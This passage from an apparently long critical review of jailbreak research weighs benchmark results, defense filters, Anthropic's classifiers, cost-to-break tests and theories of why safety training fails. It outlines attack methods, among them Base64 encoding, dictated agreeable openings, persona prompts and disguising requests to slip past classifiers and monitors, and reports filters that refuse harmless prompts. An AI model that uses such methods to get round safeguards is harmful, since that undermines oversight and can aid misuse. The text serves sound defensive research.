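| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 41.6% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 2024 | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 35.1% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23.2% | 79.5% |
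| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 61.8% | 95.0% |

All ten models are old, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved. They also don't include a baseline for requests made without a jailbreak.

Xu and colleagues describe a "qualitative leap" in recent models and say that o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both average about 17%. That is right for o1-mini, but Claude's average in their table is 23.2%, almost the same as Gemini's. Release date isn't a good guide either, since Qwen3-235B did slightly worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is two years older. The four models with the lowest averages are all closed, and the researchers could reach them only through the company's interface. For three of them, Xu and colleagues list "guardrails" among the safety measures. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the product around the model, and the test can't measure how much.

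They also state their explanation for the leap more firmly as the paper goes on. They first hypothesize that newer models resist attacks because they reason about safety before answering, went through more red teaming, and have several layers of protection. In the summary at the end of the same passage, they write that the resilience "arises from" these things, though no experiment in the paper varies any of them.

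Xu and colleagues did test one rival explanation, that newer models did well because their developers had trained them on HarmBench. They wrote new requests that overlapped little with the benchmark, and they trained two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench to see how much exposure would help. They say both models were released before HarmBench, but Qwen2.5-7B came out several months after it. They conclude that the newer models' gains come mainly from better data, training and red teaming.

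The results suggest a weaker conclusion, that exposure to the benchmark probably doesn't fully explain why attacks succeed less often on o1-mini and Claude. On HarmBench, the two older models' attack success rates had been 40.2 percentage points higher on average than those of o1-mini and Claude, and training on the benchmark removed 27.9 of those points. On the new requests, it removed 26.1 of 36.0 points. Exposure alone therefore closed about 70% of the gap in both cases. Low success rates on the new requests can't rule out exposure, because the deliberately exposed models kept nearly all of their improvement on them.

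Some of the data also look unreliable. Two attacks that never worked on Qwen2.5-Max with HarmBench requests succeeded on 74% and 66% of the new requests. Either something went wrong in the HarmBench runs or the model treated the benchmark's requests differently. The 13 success rates for the retrained Mistral on HarmBench are identical to the 13 for the retrained Qwen on the new requests, which is probably a copying error. For Claude, the main table gives one attack a success rate of 26.5% on HarmBench and the appendix gives it 5%. These problems don't overturn the broad result that some models were much harder to attack than others, but they leave little reason to trust differences of a few points, or even 20.

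The scoring was more careful than in much of the literature. GPT-4o rated each reply for harmfulness, Llama Guard served as a second judge, and people settled the disagreements. But people didn't review replies on which the two judges agreed, so they would have missed any mistake that both made. Llama Guard was also one of the five defenses under test, which is a mild case of the overlap that Rando and colleagues warn about. The effect was probably small, because Llama Guard was only the second judge and didn't come out as the best defense.

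Xu and colleagues separately compared judges on 300 human-labeled examples. (The main text counts four judges, but the appendix describes seven.) A judge made of several cooperating models came within 0.34 percentage points of the attack success rate based on human labels. Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points and a simple yes-or-no prompt by 11.66. This measure compares totals, so missed successes and false alarms can cancel out. The judges tended to make mistakes when a reply opened agreeably or put harmful content in a story. Several attacks are designed to produce such replies, so each judge's error rate probably differs from attack to attack.

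Two of the paper's newer measures also need careful reading. "Stability" is the spread of results when the researchers repeat an attack. Zero is the best score, but an attack that fails every time also scores zero. The "concentration index" measures how far an attack's successes are concentrated in a few models. With ten models, it runs from 0.10 for an attack that works equally well on all of them to 1 for an attack that works on only one. LLM-Adaptive, an attack that steers the model toward an agreeable opening, scored 0.16, tied for the highest of the 13 attacks. It succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four. The paper nevertheless lists it among the attacks with a low index.

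### Transfer, shared flaws and shallow alignment

To test whether attacks carry over between models, Xu and colleagues built prompts against four models and sent them to three others. The average success rate on the other three ranged from 3.7% for a cipher attack to 43.4% for LLM-Adaptive, and the mean over all 13 attacks was about 22%.

They also report a transfer ratio, which is an attack's success rate on the new model divided by its rate on the original. One attack, DrAttack, had an average ratio of 2.62, even though its success rate on the new models was only 11.4%. The ratio is high because DrAttack hardly worked on some of the original models, such as Claude, where it succeeded 2.5% of the time. Dividing by such a small rate can give a high ratio even if the attack rarely succeeds on the new model.

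They infer an "inherent vulnerability from shared generative priors" from these results. By this they mean that language models learn to cooperate and to continue whatever text has begun, and that these habits leave all of them open to jailbreaks. The transfer test is weak evidence for this claim, though it may be true. Models can share weaknesses because their developers used similar safety data or copied each other's training methods. The Qwen and Llama families appear on both sides of the test, so some of the transfer is between related models. And if the flaw is inherent in how models generate text, it is hard to see why LLM-Adaptive almost always works on six models and almost never on four. Something about those four systems, either their training or their filters, suppresses these habits. A better test would give one pretrained model several kinds of safety training and check whether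 the same attacks still worked on every version.

Xu and colleagues' call for research to move beyond shallow alignment has a similar problem. The most direct way to test for shallow alignment, where safety training affects little more than the start of a reply, is to write an agreeable start for the model and see whether it continues. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who can do that. LLM-Adaptive comes closest, but it has to get the model to write the opening, so a failed attack doesn't show what the model would have done after an agreeable start. Their results are compatible with shallow alignment in some models, but a survey shouldn't cite them as a test of it.

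### A filter that stops eleven attacks of thirteen

Xu and colleagues tried their five defenses on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They score a defense by the share of previously successful attacks that it stops:

$$\text{DSR} = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the attack success rate without the defense and $\alpha_d$ is the rate with it. The table averages their scores over the 13 attacks and adds the two that gave the best filter most trouble: ActorBreaker, which works through a conversation of several turns, and Multijail, which translates the request. Each cell gives Mistral first and Llama second.

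| Defense | How it works | Average | ActorBreaker | Multijail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the system prompt | 31% / 91% | 15% / 62% | 78% / 95% |
| Llama Guard | Screens messages with a separate model | 69% / 58% | 21% / 52% | 87% / 72% |
| Hidden State Guard | Reads a model's internal activity before it replies | 88% / 92% | 32% / 46% | 20% / 49% |
| Aligner | Rewrites the finished reply | 45% / 39% | 65% / 2% | 34% / 51% |
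| CircuitBreaker | Trains the model further | 71% / 77% | 63% / 24% | 86% / 78% |

Hidden State Guard stopped at least 96% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded for every attack except ActorBreaker and Multijail. That is 11 of 13 attacks, although the count given in the text is "nine out of eleven". On Mistral, it stopped 32% of the ActorBreaker attempts that would have succeeded. ActorBreaker worked about 76% of the time without the filter, so it would still work about 52% of the time with it.

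Xu and colleagues conclude that filters placed before the model work best. Their results support this fairly well for Mistral. On Llama, though, adding a few sentences of instructions did about as well on average as Hidden State Guard, and did better against both attacks that gave it trouble. The ranking depends on the model, and two small models are too few to establish a general one.

None of the attacks was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defense it faced. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that defenses like Hidden State Guard still need to be tested against adaptive attacks. The defense table is therefore evidence about known attacks, which is useful to someone running a product. It provides hardly any evidence about safety training, except for CircuitBreaker, because the other four defenses don't change the model's parameters.

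### Separating refusal, robustness and an agent's steps

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) published a survey with experiments four months after Xu and colleagues, and its design avoids several of these problems. They measure three things separately: whether a model refuses plain harmful requests, whether it still refuses under attack, and whether an agent behaves safely in the steps leading to its final reply. An agent is a system in which a model plans, uses tools and keeps a memory. Each agent used one of two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, to write its final reply.

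With no attack and no added defense, Qwen gave harmful help on 3.67% of harmful requests and Llama on 2.51%. The researchers then ran nine attacks on Llama alone, using 50 requests. The attacks' success rates averaged 34% and ranged from 0% to 76%, so someone with all nine could get harmful answers to at least 76% of the requests. The rates with and without attacks aren't perfectly comparable, because the two sets of requests came from different benchmarks.

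Mia and colleagues conclude that a model that refuses plain requests won't necessarily resist jailbreaks. They tested one small model, which is enough to support this conclusion because a single counterexample disproves a general rule. But Mia and colleagues sometimes write as if the result also showed how well modern models in general resist jailbreaks, which can't be determined from one small model.

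In a test of 50 requests, each request accounts for two percentage points of the success rate. An attack that worked 11 times scores 22%, but its true rate could easily be from about 13% to 35%. One defense appeared to raise that attack's success rate from 22% to 28%, but that is a difference of three requests and could well be due to chance.

They also tested the defenses on harmless requests. Prompt Guard stopped every attack, but it also refused all 250 harmless prompts in the test. JBShield, which reads a model's internal activity much as Hidden State Guard does, cut the average attack success rate from 34% to 3.6%, but it refused 40% of the harmless prompts with Qwen and 88% with Llama. Xu and colleagues found that Hidden State Guard barely reduced usefulness, but they tested this on mathematics, logic and question answering, which a filter for harmful requests is unlikely to block.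 Their result therefore doesn't rule out that Hidden State Guard also refuses harmless prompts.

In tests on agents, an attack called TRACE, which breaks a harmful task into steps, raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%. The success rate for final replies fell from 13.5% to 11.5%, or from seven of 52 tasks to six. When the researchers added a defense that has the model check its own answer, no final reply was harmful, but 94% of the plans still were. A survey that covered only final replies would make TRACE look ineffective and the defense look perfect.

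Figures for intermediate steps need a baseline, as success rates do. Even with no attack, the judge rated 75% of the agent's task-related tool use as unsafe, and under TRACE that figure fell to 68%. TRACE also works by producing a step-by-step plan for something harmful, so a high rate of unsafe plans is partly a result of the attack's design. An unsafe plan matters more if the agent acts on it. If the agent sends an email or runs a program before the final check, refusing at the end is too late to prevent that action. The relevant figure for the security reading is therefore the number of harmful actions the agent completed.

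## Testing the claim that jailbreaks are a security problem

No computer system is perfectly secure, so security engineers usually try to make attacks not worth the money, time, skill or risk of getting caught. The strongest version of the security reading applies this standard to jailbreaks. Some input will probably always get past a model's refusals, but a company can put filters around the model, watch for abuse, ban accounts and fix the flaws that successful attacks reveal, until most attackers give up. On this view, we should judge the deployed product by how hard it is to break.

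Account bans show why the product matters. Suppose each message from an attacker has a 0.1% chance of working ($p$) and a 5% chance of getting the account banned ($b$). The chance that a message works before the first ban is

$$\frac{p}{p+b} = \frac{0.001}{0.051} \approx 2\%,$$

so the attacker would use up about 50 accounts for each success. Without bans, the same attacker would need about 1,000 messages, which a script could send fairly quickly from one account. The model is equally vulnerable in both cases.

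A dispute in June 2026 over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 depended on this distinction. A researcher had shared examples of apparently harmful output. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that its critical safeguards are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals doesn't turn them off. The company added that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, already public information. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, but a model can indeed comply with a request without giving the attacker anything dangerous.

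### How filters and patches work

Most filters are classifiers, models that score how likely text is to be harmful. An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers. An output classifier checks the reply, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway. The company chooses a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless messages.

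Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests near the boundary to be surer of stopping harmful ones. It calls this extra caution a "safety margin" and set a wider one for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less knowledge of biology, instead of refusing it outright.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers from a "constitution", a written set of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used it to generate synthetic training examples, then added variations of those examples and a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms. A developer can cover a new threat by revising the constitution and generating more examples.

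Companies usually patch a language model by adding a reported attack and its variants to the training data of the model or the classifier, adjusting a filter, or blocking a known prompt. In ordinary software, by contrast, an engineer can often find the faulty line and rewrite it. Companies learn of attacks from their own monitoring, bounty programs that pay people to report them, and outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. *From bugs to bypasses*, by the institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how to adapt the software industry's disclosure practices to AI safeguards.

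Companies have to respond quickly because attackers share what they find. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, one attack that works across many harmful requests. If an expert needs seven hours to find one and 1,000 people use it before the company reacts, the search works out to about 25 seconds per user.

Detectors also go out of date as attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compares continually retraining the detector on recent traffic with a method called active monitoring. Active monitoring tests whether a suspected jailbreak makes a model produce harmful output, and rates the jailbreak's strength by how many of ten types of harm it elicits. It was less accurate overall, but it depends less on new attacks resembling old ones.

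### Ten attacks against six filters

Most jailbreak papers test a model without the filters that a real product would have. Xin, Chen and colleagues added these filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026). They collected 417 harmful requests from existing benchmarks and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They then ran ten attacks on seven models and checked whether six filters flagged the attacker's message or the model's reply. Their main finding is that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack technique, so earlier papers probably overstated how well these attacks work in practice.

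The table gives their results for each filter. The last column shows the range over the eight attacks they ran on GPT-4o. "Let through" means the filter flagged neither the message nor the reply.

| Filter | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Jailbreak attempts on GPT-4o let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% | 23% to 50% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 3% to 48% |
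| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% to 29% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0% to 63% |
| GradSafe (reads only the message) | 97% | 12% | 3% to 100% |
| o3, a general reasoning model | 99% | 14% | 0% to 4% |

"At least one filter" is a low bar when PromptGuard is one of the six. It flagged the harmless requests too, so it detects jailbreaks in the way that a smoke alarm that never stops ringing detects fires. (The 29% in its row must be an error, since the same table has PromptGuard flagging 99% of those messages before the model even replied.)

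The results for o3 are much better evidence. It let through at most 4% of the attempts with any one attack, and each exchange took about seven seconds and cost about one cent. It also flagged 14% of the harmless requests, but these were unusually hard cases, such as a question about the history of bomb technology. A filter would raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. Llama Guard was far faster and flagged fewer harmless requests, but it missed nearly half the attempts with one of the attacks.

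The last column can also make filters look worse than they are, because it counts every attempt, including those that GPT-4o refused on its own. A security team would want to know how many attempts both got past the filter and produced something harmful. Xin and colleagues define success this way, but their main tables show the share of all attempts that the filter let through next to the attack's success rate without a filter.

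A bigger limitation is that the attackers mostly weren't trying to beat filters. They built their prompts to get past a model's refusals, and a second model can easily flag many of those prompts as suspicious. The study is therefore good evidence about published jailbreaks, but not about attacks adapted to the filters.

Combining filters can also stop more attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 19 attacks and 15 defenses and found no single best defense, but some combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. A second filter helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks.

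### What Anthropic's classifiers cost and what they stopped

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. The team, at Anthropic, had found two ways to get past the first version. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer text so that the input classifier didn't recognize it, or they could get the model to answer in disguised terms that looked innocent to the output classifier, which had no access to the question.

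The team responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they put a check that needs less compute in front of it. In the final system, that check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal activity the model already produces. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The two work well together because their errors overlap less than those of two full classifiers.

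Anthropic tested each version by paying people to find universal jailbreaks for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
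|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computing. Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the new design can't account for most of that drop, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

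The gain in robustness is harder to establish because the counts are so small. If the final system were no better than the older design, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight such vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, which is somewhat firmer evidence that the newer approach helps. The comparison is rough because the systems guarded different models and the team changed the questions and bounties over time.

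No participant found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions, after an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. Participants also failed against the earlier two-classifier system, but a footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure of a bounty program's participants to find such an attack therefore doesn't show that better-equipped attackers would fail too.

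Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of the questions right on a hard science test when they were asked without disguise, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks that broke up requests and disguised replies. That would be a serious handicap for someone who needs correct instructions, but it may not last. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost about a third of its performance on average. Stronger models lost less, and the most advanced jailbreaks caused almost no loss.

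The 0.05% refusal rate doesn't necessarily apply to newer products either. Anthropic measured it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and has since widened the safety margin for Fable 5. The newsletter Understanding AI called Fable the most locked-down public model it had seen and described harmless requests that set off the filters. It reported that Anthropic is trying to reduce these false alarms but doesn't plan to give up its aggressive approach.

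### The price of breaking a product

If a defense is judged by how much effort it takes to break, the most direct evidence is how long experts need to break it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first for biological misuse requests and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, roughly 40 times as long.

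This is encouraging, but it covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. The first was broken with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes partly reflect how little its developer had patched. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and it describes progress as uneven. Getting answers to harmful requests was often much easier outside biology, even on the same model. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team tests the major developers' safeguards, said that the team needed between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak the latest models, depending on the company.

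More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of a product's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them. That fits well with the view that jailbreaks are a security problem, since it means developers can make their products more robust by working harder on safeguards.

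A more recent comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a project of the nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the cost in dollars. The team combined 67 known jailbreak techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer then put together 500 more by hand. The team counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five areas of weapons and cyber misuse. The table shows the results from July 2026.

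| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that every frontier model has a price to break, but this test didn't find that price for two of the four models. Even with no success in 1,000 random attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, so the $14,000 is a lower limit only on the cost of this kind of search, and a cleverer search could cost less. The attacks were also static, so they didn't adjust to the target's answers, and Timm and colleagues say that attacks that do adjust work better against the strongest targets.

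The automated judge may also have undercounted successful attacks, since it missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human labelers identified. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar. In biology, the judge missed 33%, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The gap between $58 and $14,000 is far too large to be explained by these missed jailbreaks, but they do make the zeros less certain.

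The comparison also shows the limits of assessing one product at a time. An attacker who only wants an answer will use the cheapest model that is good enough, so the lowest price on the list is the one that matters to the public, even if a company can fairly say that its own product costs over $14,000 to break. Open-weight models can lower that price further, since users can switch off any filter and the developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer.

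### Whether patches last

Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defenses, including some that looked strong when first tested. Rando (2025, ICLR Blogposts) argues that patches don't fix the underlying vulnerabilities, so a patched attack often works again after a small change. He accepts that products have become more robust in practice, but attributes most of this to closed systems with many components. He considers robustness in the worst case, against the best attack anyone could devise, still unsolved.

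Some of Luo and Han's results fit his argument. They tested three well-known persona attacks, which ask the model to play an unrestricted character, with five tries per request. The attacks worked on at most 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than making the request directly. Luo and Han think developers had trained the models against these fixed personas. Yet the best attack that disguised the request, with 36 tries, still worked on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are old now, but this is the pattern we would expect if developers had blocked one family of attacks but not others.

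The July 2026 tests support both interpretations. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording. The rewritten versions worked well on Grok and Gemini, as Rando would predict, but never met the bar on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the defenses of those two products must cover more than a list of known prompts. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that the expert found in biology fell from ten to zero, while the other four areas stayed about as weak or got worse. That looks like a repair to one area, unless the judge's trouble with biology explains the drop.

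People who see jailbreaks as a security problem can accept nearly all of this, because they claim only that a patch makes the next attack harder, not that it removes the weakness. The UK AI Security Institute similarly argues that delay is useful. It expects other developers to eventually build equally capable models without good safeguards, but says strong defenses on today's best models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which hospitals, software companies and governments can prepare.

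This is a good reply as long as jailbreaking does take more effort. Seven hours of expert work will put off a curious teenager. It is much less likely to stop a well-funded group that wants help with a weapon, and it stops almost nobody once someone has published the resulting jailbreak. A survey that relies on this argument should therefore say which attacker it has in mind and how quickly the company responds, not just that a defense "raises the bar".

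### What a working filter leaves open

A filter can block jailbreaks even if the model has learned nothing from safety training. Cunningham and colleagues compare systems guarding different Claude models and argue that the choice of model makes little difference, because the classifier largely determines how robust the whole system is. If they are right, their results are excellent evidence about the product's robustness but almost none about the model's safety training.

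Filters are trained models too, and they show the same mismatched generalization as chat models. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, GradSafe flagged 97% of plain harmful requests but none of those that one attack had disguised as a coding task for GPT-4o. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports a smaller drop for Llama Guard, which stopped 81.64% of unsafe prompts on their own and 57.48% of them when combined with jailbreaks.

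The problem can be worse for a filter, because companies like filters to be small and cheap. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an attacker may be able to communicate with a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitor can't decode. A probe on the model's own activity may help here, since it can use whatever the model has decoded. But the probe is also trained on examples, and the similar filter that Xu and colleagues tested did badly on translated requests. A defense outside the model therefore still has part of the generalization problem.

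### Results that would count against the security reading

One more jailbreak doesn't refute a claim about the resources a jailbreak requires. The claim could become impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that the attack required enough resources. To make it testable, someone has to specify in advance the attacker, the resources a successful attack should require, and the acceptable rate of false refusals.

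The best test would be for outside experts to measure repeatedly how much time and effort it takes to break the filters, using attacks designed for them. If several companies kept adding filters and patches over a year or two, and experts still broke each new release in minutes, the claim that these measures make attacks harder would be wrong. The claim would also be doubtful if companies could keep attacks hard only by refusing so many harmless requests that people stopped using the product.

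A more direct test would be to wait until a company fixes a reported attack, then compare how long testers take to find a working variant with how long it took to find the original. If the second search is consistently as quick as the first, even after the company has trained on many variants, patching isn't providing lasting security. The comparison would have to use new testers or allow for what the original testers learned, since experience breaking a system makes it easier to break again.

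## Testing the claim that safety training generalizes poorly

When a company fixes one jailbreak but a small variation still works, the fix hasn't generalized. Surveys that interpret jailbreaks as a failure of safety training claim that safety training as a whole has this problem. They usually cite the July 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues, who designed their attacks around competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

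An attacker exploits competing objectives by writing a message that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless instruction or producing very improbable text. An attacker exploits mismatched generalization by using a kind of input, such as Base64, that the model can interpret but that its safety training probably didn't cover.

### The experiment behind the two causes

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a control that sent the plain request, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They based most of the others on the two causes and took a few from a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks. The main test used 32 requests from the companies' red teaming, and the researchers labeled every reply by hand. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered.

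| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Dictating an agreeable opening for the reply | 22% | 0% |
| Dictating a neutral opening instead | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| A popular persona prompt | 75% | 0% |
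| The strongest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

They then ran the three best attacks on 317 requests they hadn't seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of the requests to GPT-4 and 99% of those to Claude.

The companies had used examples like these 32 requests to guide their safety training, so the models had very likely trained on the same topics. The attacks must have worked because of how they presented the requests, not because the topics were new.

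The best evidence for competing objectives comes from comparing rules that forbid refusal wording with an inverted version of those rules. GPT-4 answered eight of the 32 requests when given the rules and none when given the inverted version. The two messages look equally odd, so oddness alone can't explain the difference. The comparison of openings is weaker evidence, since the difference between seven requests and two could be due to chance.

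The evidence for mismatched generalization is less direct. Wei and colleagues couldn't see the training data of any model they tested, and they acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. The Base64 results also fit the standard explanation less well than surveys suggest. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 refused 88% of the time, so its refusals mostly extended to Base64. The attack worked much better when the reply was in Base64 too. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model's partly written reply influences whether it refuses, and they note that dictating an agreeable opening exploits the same property, but they classify the dictated opening under competing objectives.

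There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and persona attacks almost always failed on it. (The paper reports a 0% success rate, but its table shows one of these attacks working on three of the 32 requests.) Claude also refused a harmless request when it was framed with the same personas. It seems to have learned to refuse role play rather than harmful requests, and other attacks still worked.

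### Why scale might not help

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't remove either cause. For competing objectives, they point to the limit that RLHF places on how far a model can drift from the original. Leaving out an extra term for predicting pretraining text, the training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to message $x$, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, KL measures how far the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution has a known form. It gives the odds of a harmful answer $h$ against a refusal $f$ as

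$$\frac{\pi(h \mid x)}{\pi(f \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(h \mid x)}{\pi_0(f \mid x)}\; e^{-(r_f - r_h)/\beta}.$$

An attack can raise the first factor on the right. Suppose a prompt makes the starting model 1,000 times as likely to help as to refuse. Refusal is then the more likely reply after training only if its reward exceeds the reward for helping by more than $\beta \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. Model size doesn't appear in the formula, which supports the argument about scale.

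But the formula doesn't show that jailbreaks are inherent in practice. The probability of the harmful answer never reaches zero, but a developer can make it extremely low by rewarding refusals more. This would probably also cause some needless refusals. The formula also assumes ideal training and applies only to messages that the training covered. For any other message, the result depends on how the model generalizes.

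Some weaknesses shrank from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while others appeared. GPT-4's ability to read Base64 created a new weakness, which fits the mismatched generalization argument that new abilities bring new weaknesses. But the popular persona prompt, which worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, was less effective on GPT-4.

These results are now dated. The closest recent counterpart to the 2023 combination attacks is the July 2026 test by Timm and colleagues, in which random combinations of known techniques produced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All three models are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, so greater capability neither guaranteed robustness nor ruled it out. That fits the claim that scale alone isn't enough. Wei and colleagues also make a stronger claim in their conclusion, that more data and scale can't fix the problem at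 all. The 2026 results can't settle that claim, because Fable 5 has external filters and the test doesn't distinguish attacks the filters blocked from attacks the model refused.

### Drawing the causes as a map of the training data

Peláez-González and colleagues turn the two causes into regions on a map. The largest region, $S$, is all the text covered by pretraining. Each piece of text has one score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for harmfulness. Inside $S$ are two smaller regions, $H$ and $D$, which contain the helpful and harmful examples from the preference data. The weaknesses are then places on the map:

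- Competing objectives are the overlap, $H \cap D$, where a reply is both helpful and harmful.
- Mismatched generalization is everything the preference data left out, $S \setminus (H \cup D)$.
- Lack of robustness, the weakness they add, is any part of $D$ with too few examples, where a small change to the input can turn a refusal into an answer.

A question about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed would fall in the overlap, since the answer could protect one person and help another do harm. A harmful request in a rare language would fall outside both smaller regions. A harmful request with a few typos might fall in a sparse part of $D$.

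The map predicts that new kinds of input will be weak spots at first and improve as developers add safety examples for them. For example, when developers teach a model to read images, they can scrape new pretraining data cheaply but have to produce much of the safety data by hand, so $S$ should grow faster than $H$ and $D$.

Classifying a particular attack is harder. There is no sharp line between "too few examples" and "no examples", and almost every message a user sends is new if one compares it word for word. Coverage therefore depends on how one measures similarity, which Peláez-González and colleagues don't specify. A Zulu translation of an English request in the safety data is well inside $D$ if one compares meaning, but far outside it if one compares wording.

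The surveys and papers disagree about such cases. Wei and colleagues list replacing a sensitive word with a synonym under mismatched generalization, while Peláez-González and colleagues list it under lack of robustness. Peláez-González and colleagues also put ten text attacks in a mixed category, and two of those attacks use all three weaknesses.

### One attack with two explanations

The difficulty is clearest when an attacker tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Wei and colleagues attribute this attack's success to competing objectives. In their account, the model follows the harmless instruction about how to begin, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation of what it has written.

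Peláez-González and colleagues consider an attacker who can write the opening of the model's reply directly. They call this "output mismatched generalization". On their account, the safety data may well include the harmful request, but it didn't prepare the model to continue from the middle of an answer. In either version of the attack, the model has to continue after a harmful request and an agreeable first line.

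Anwar and colleagues suggest training a model to backtrack after a reply opens by agreeing to a request, which could help decide between these accounts. If a modest number of examples fixed the weakness, even for openings not included in them, missing data would be the better explanation. If the model still complied, and did so more often under more forceful instructions, a conflict between goals would be more likely. Both accounts could also be partly true, especially if safety training changes little beyond the first few words of a reply.

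Mismatched generalization and competing objectives overlap even within the 2023 paper. Wei and colleagues give unusual output formats such as JSON as an example of mismatched generalization. They also give "style injection" as an example of competing objectives, and one of their two style-injection attacks asks for JSON. So if a survey reports that most attacks come from one cause, I'd want to know how its writers classified attacks like this one before giving the count much weight.

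### Three failures under one name

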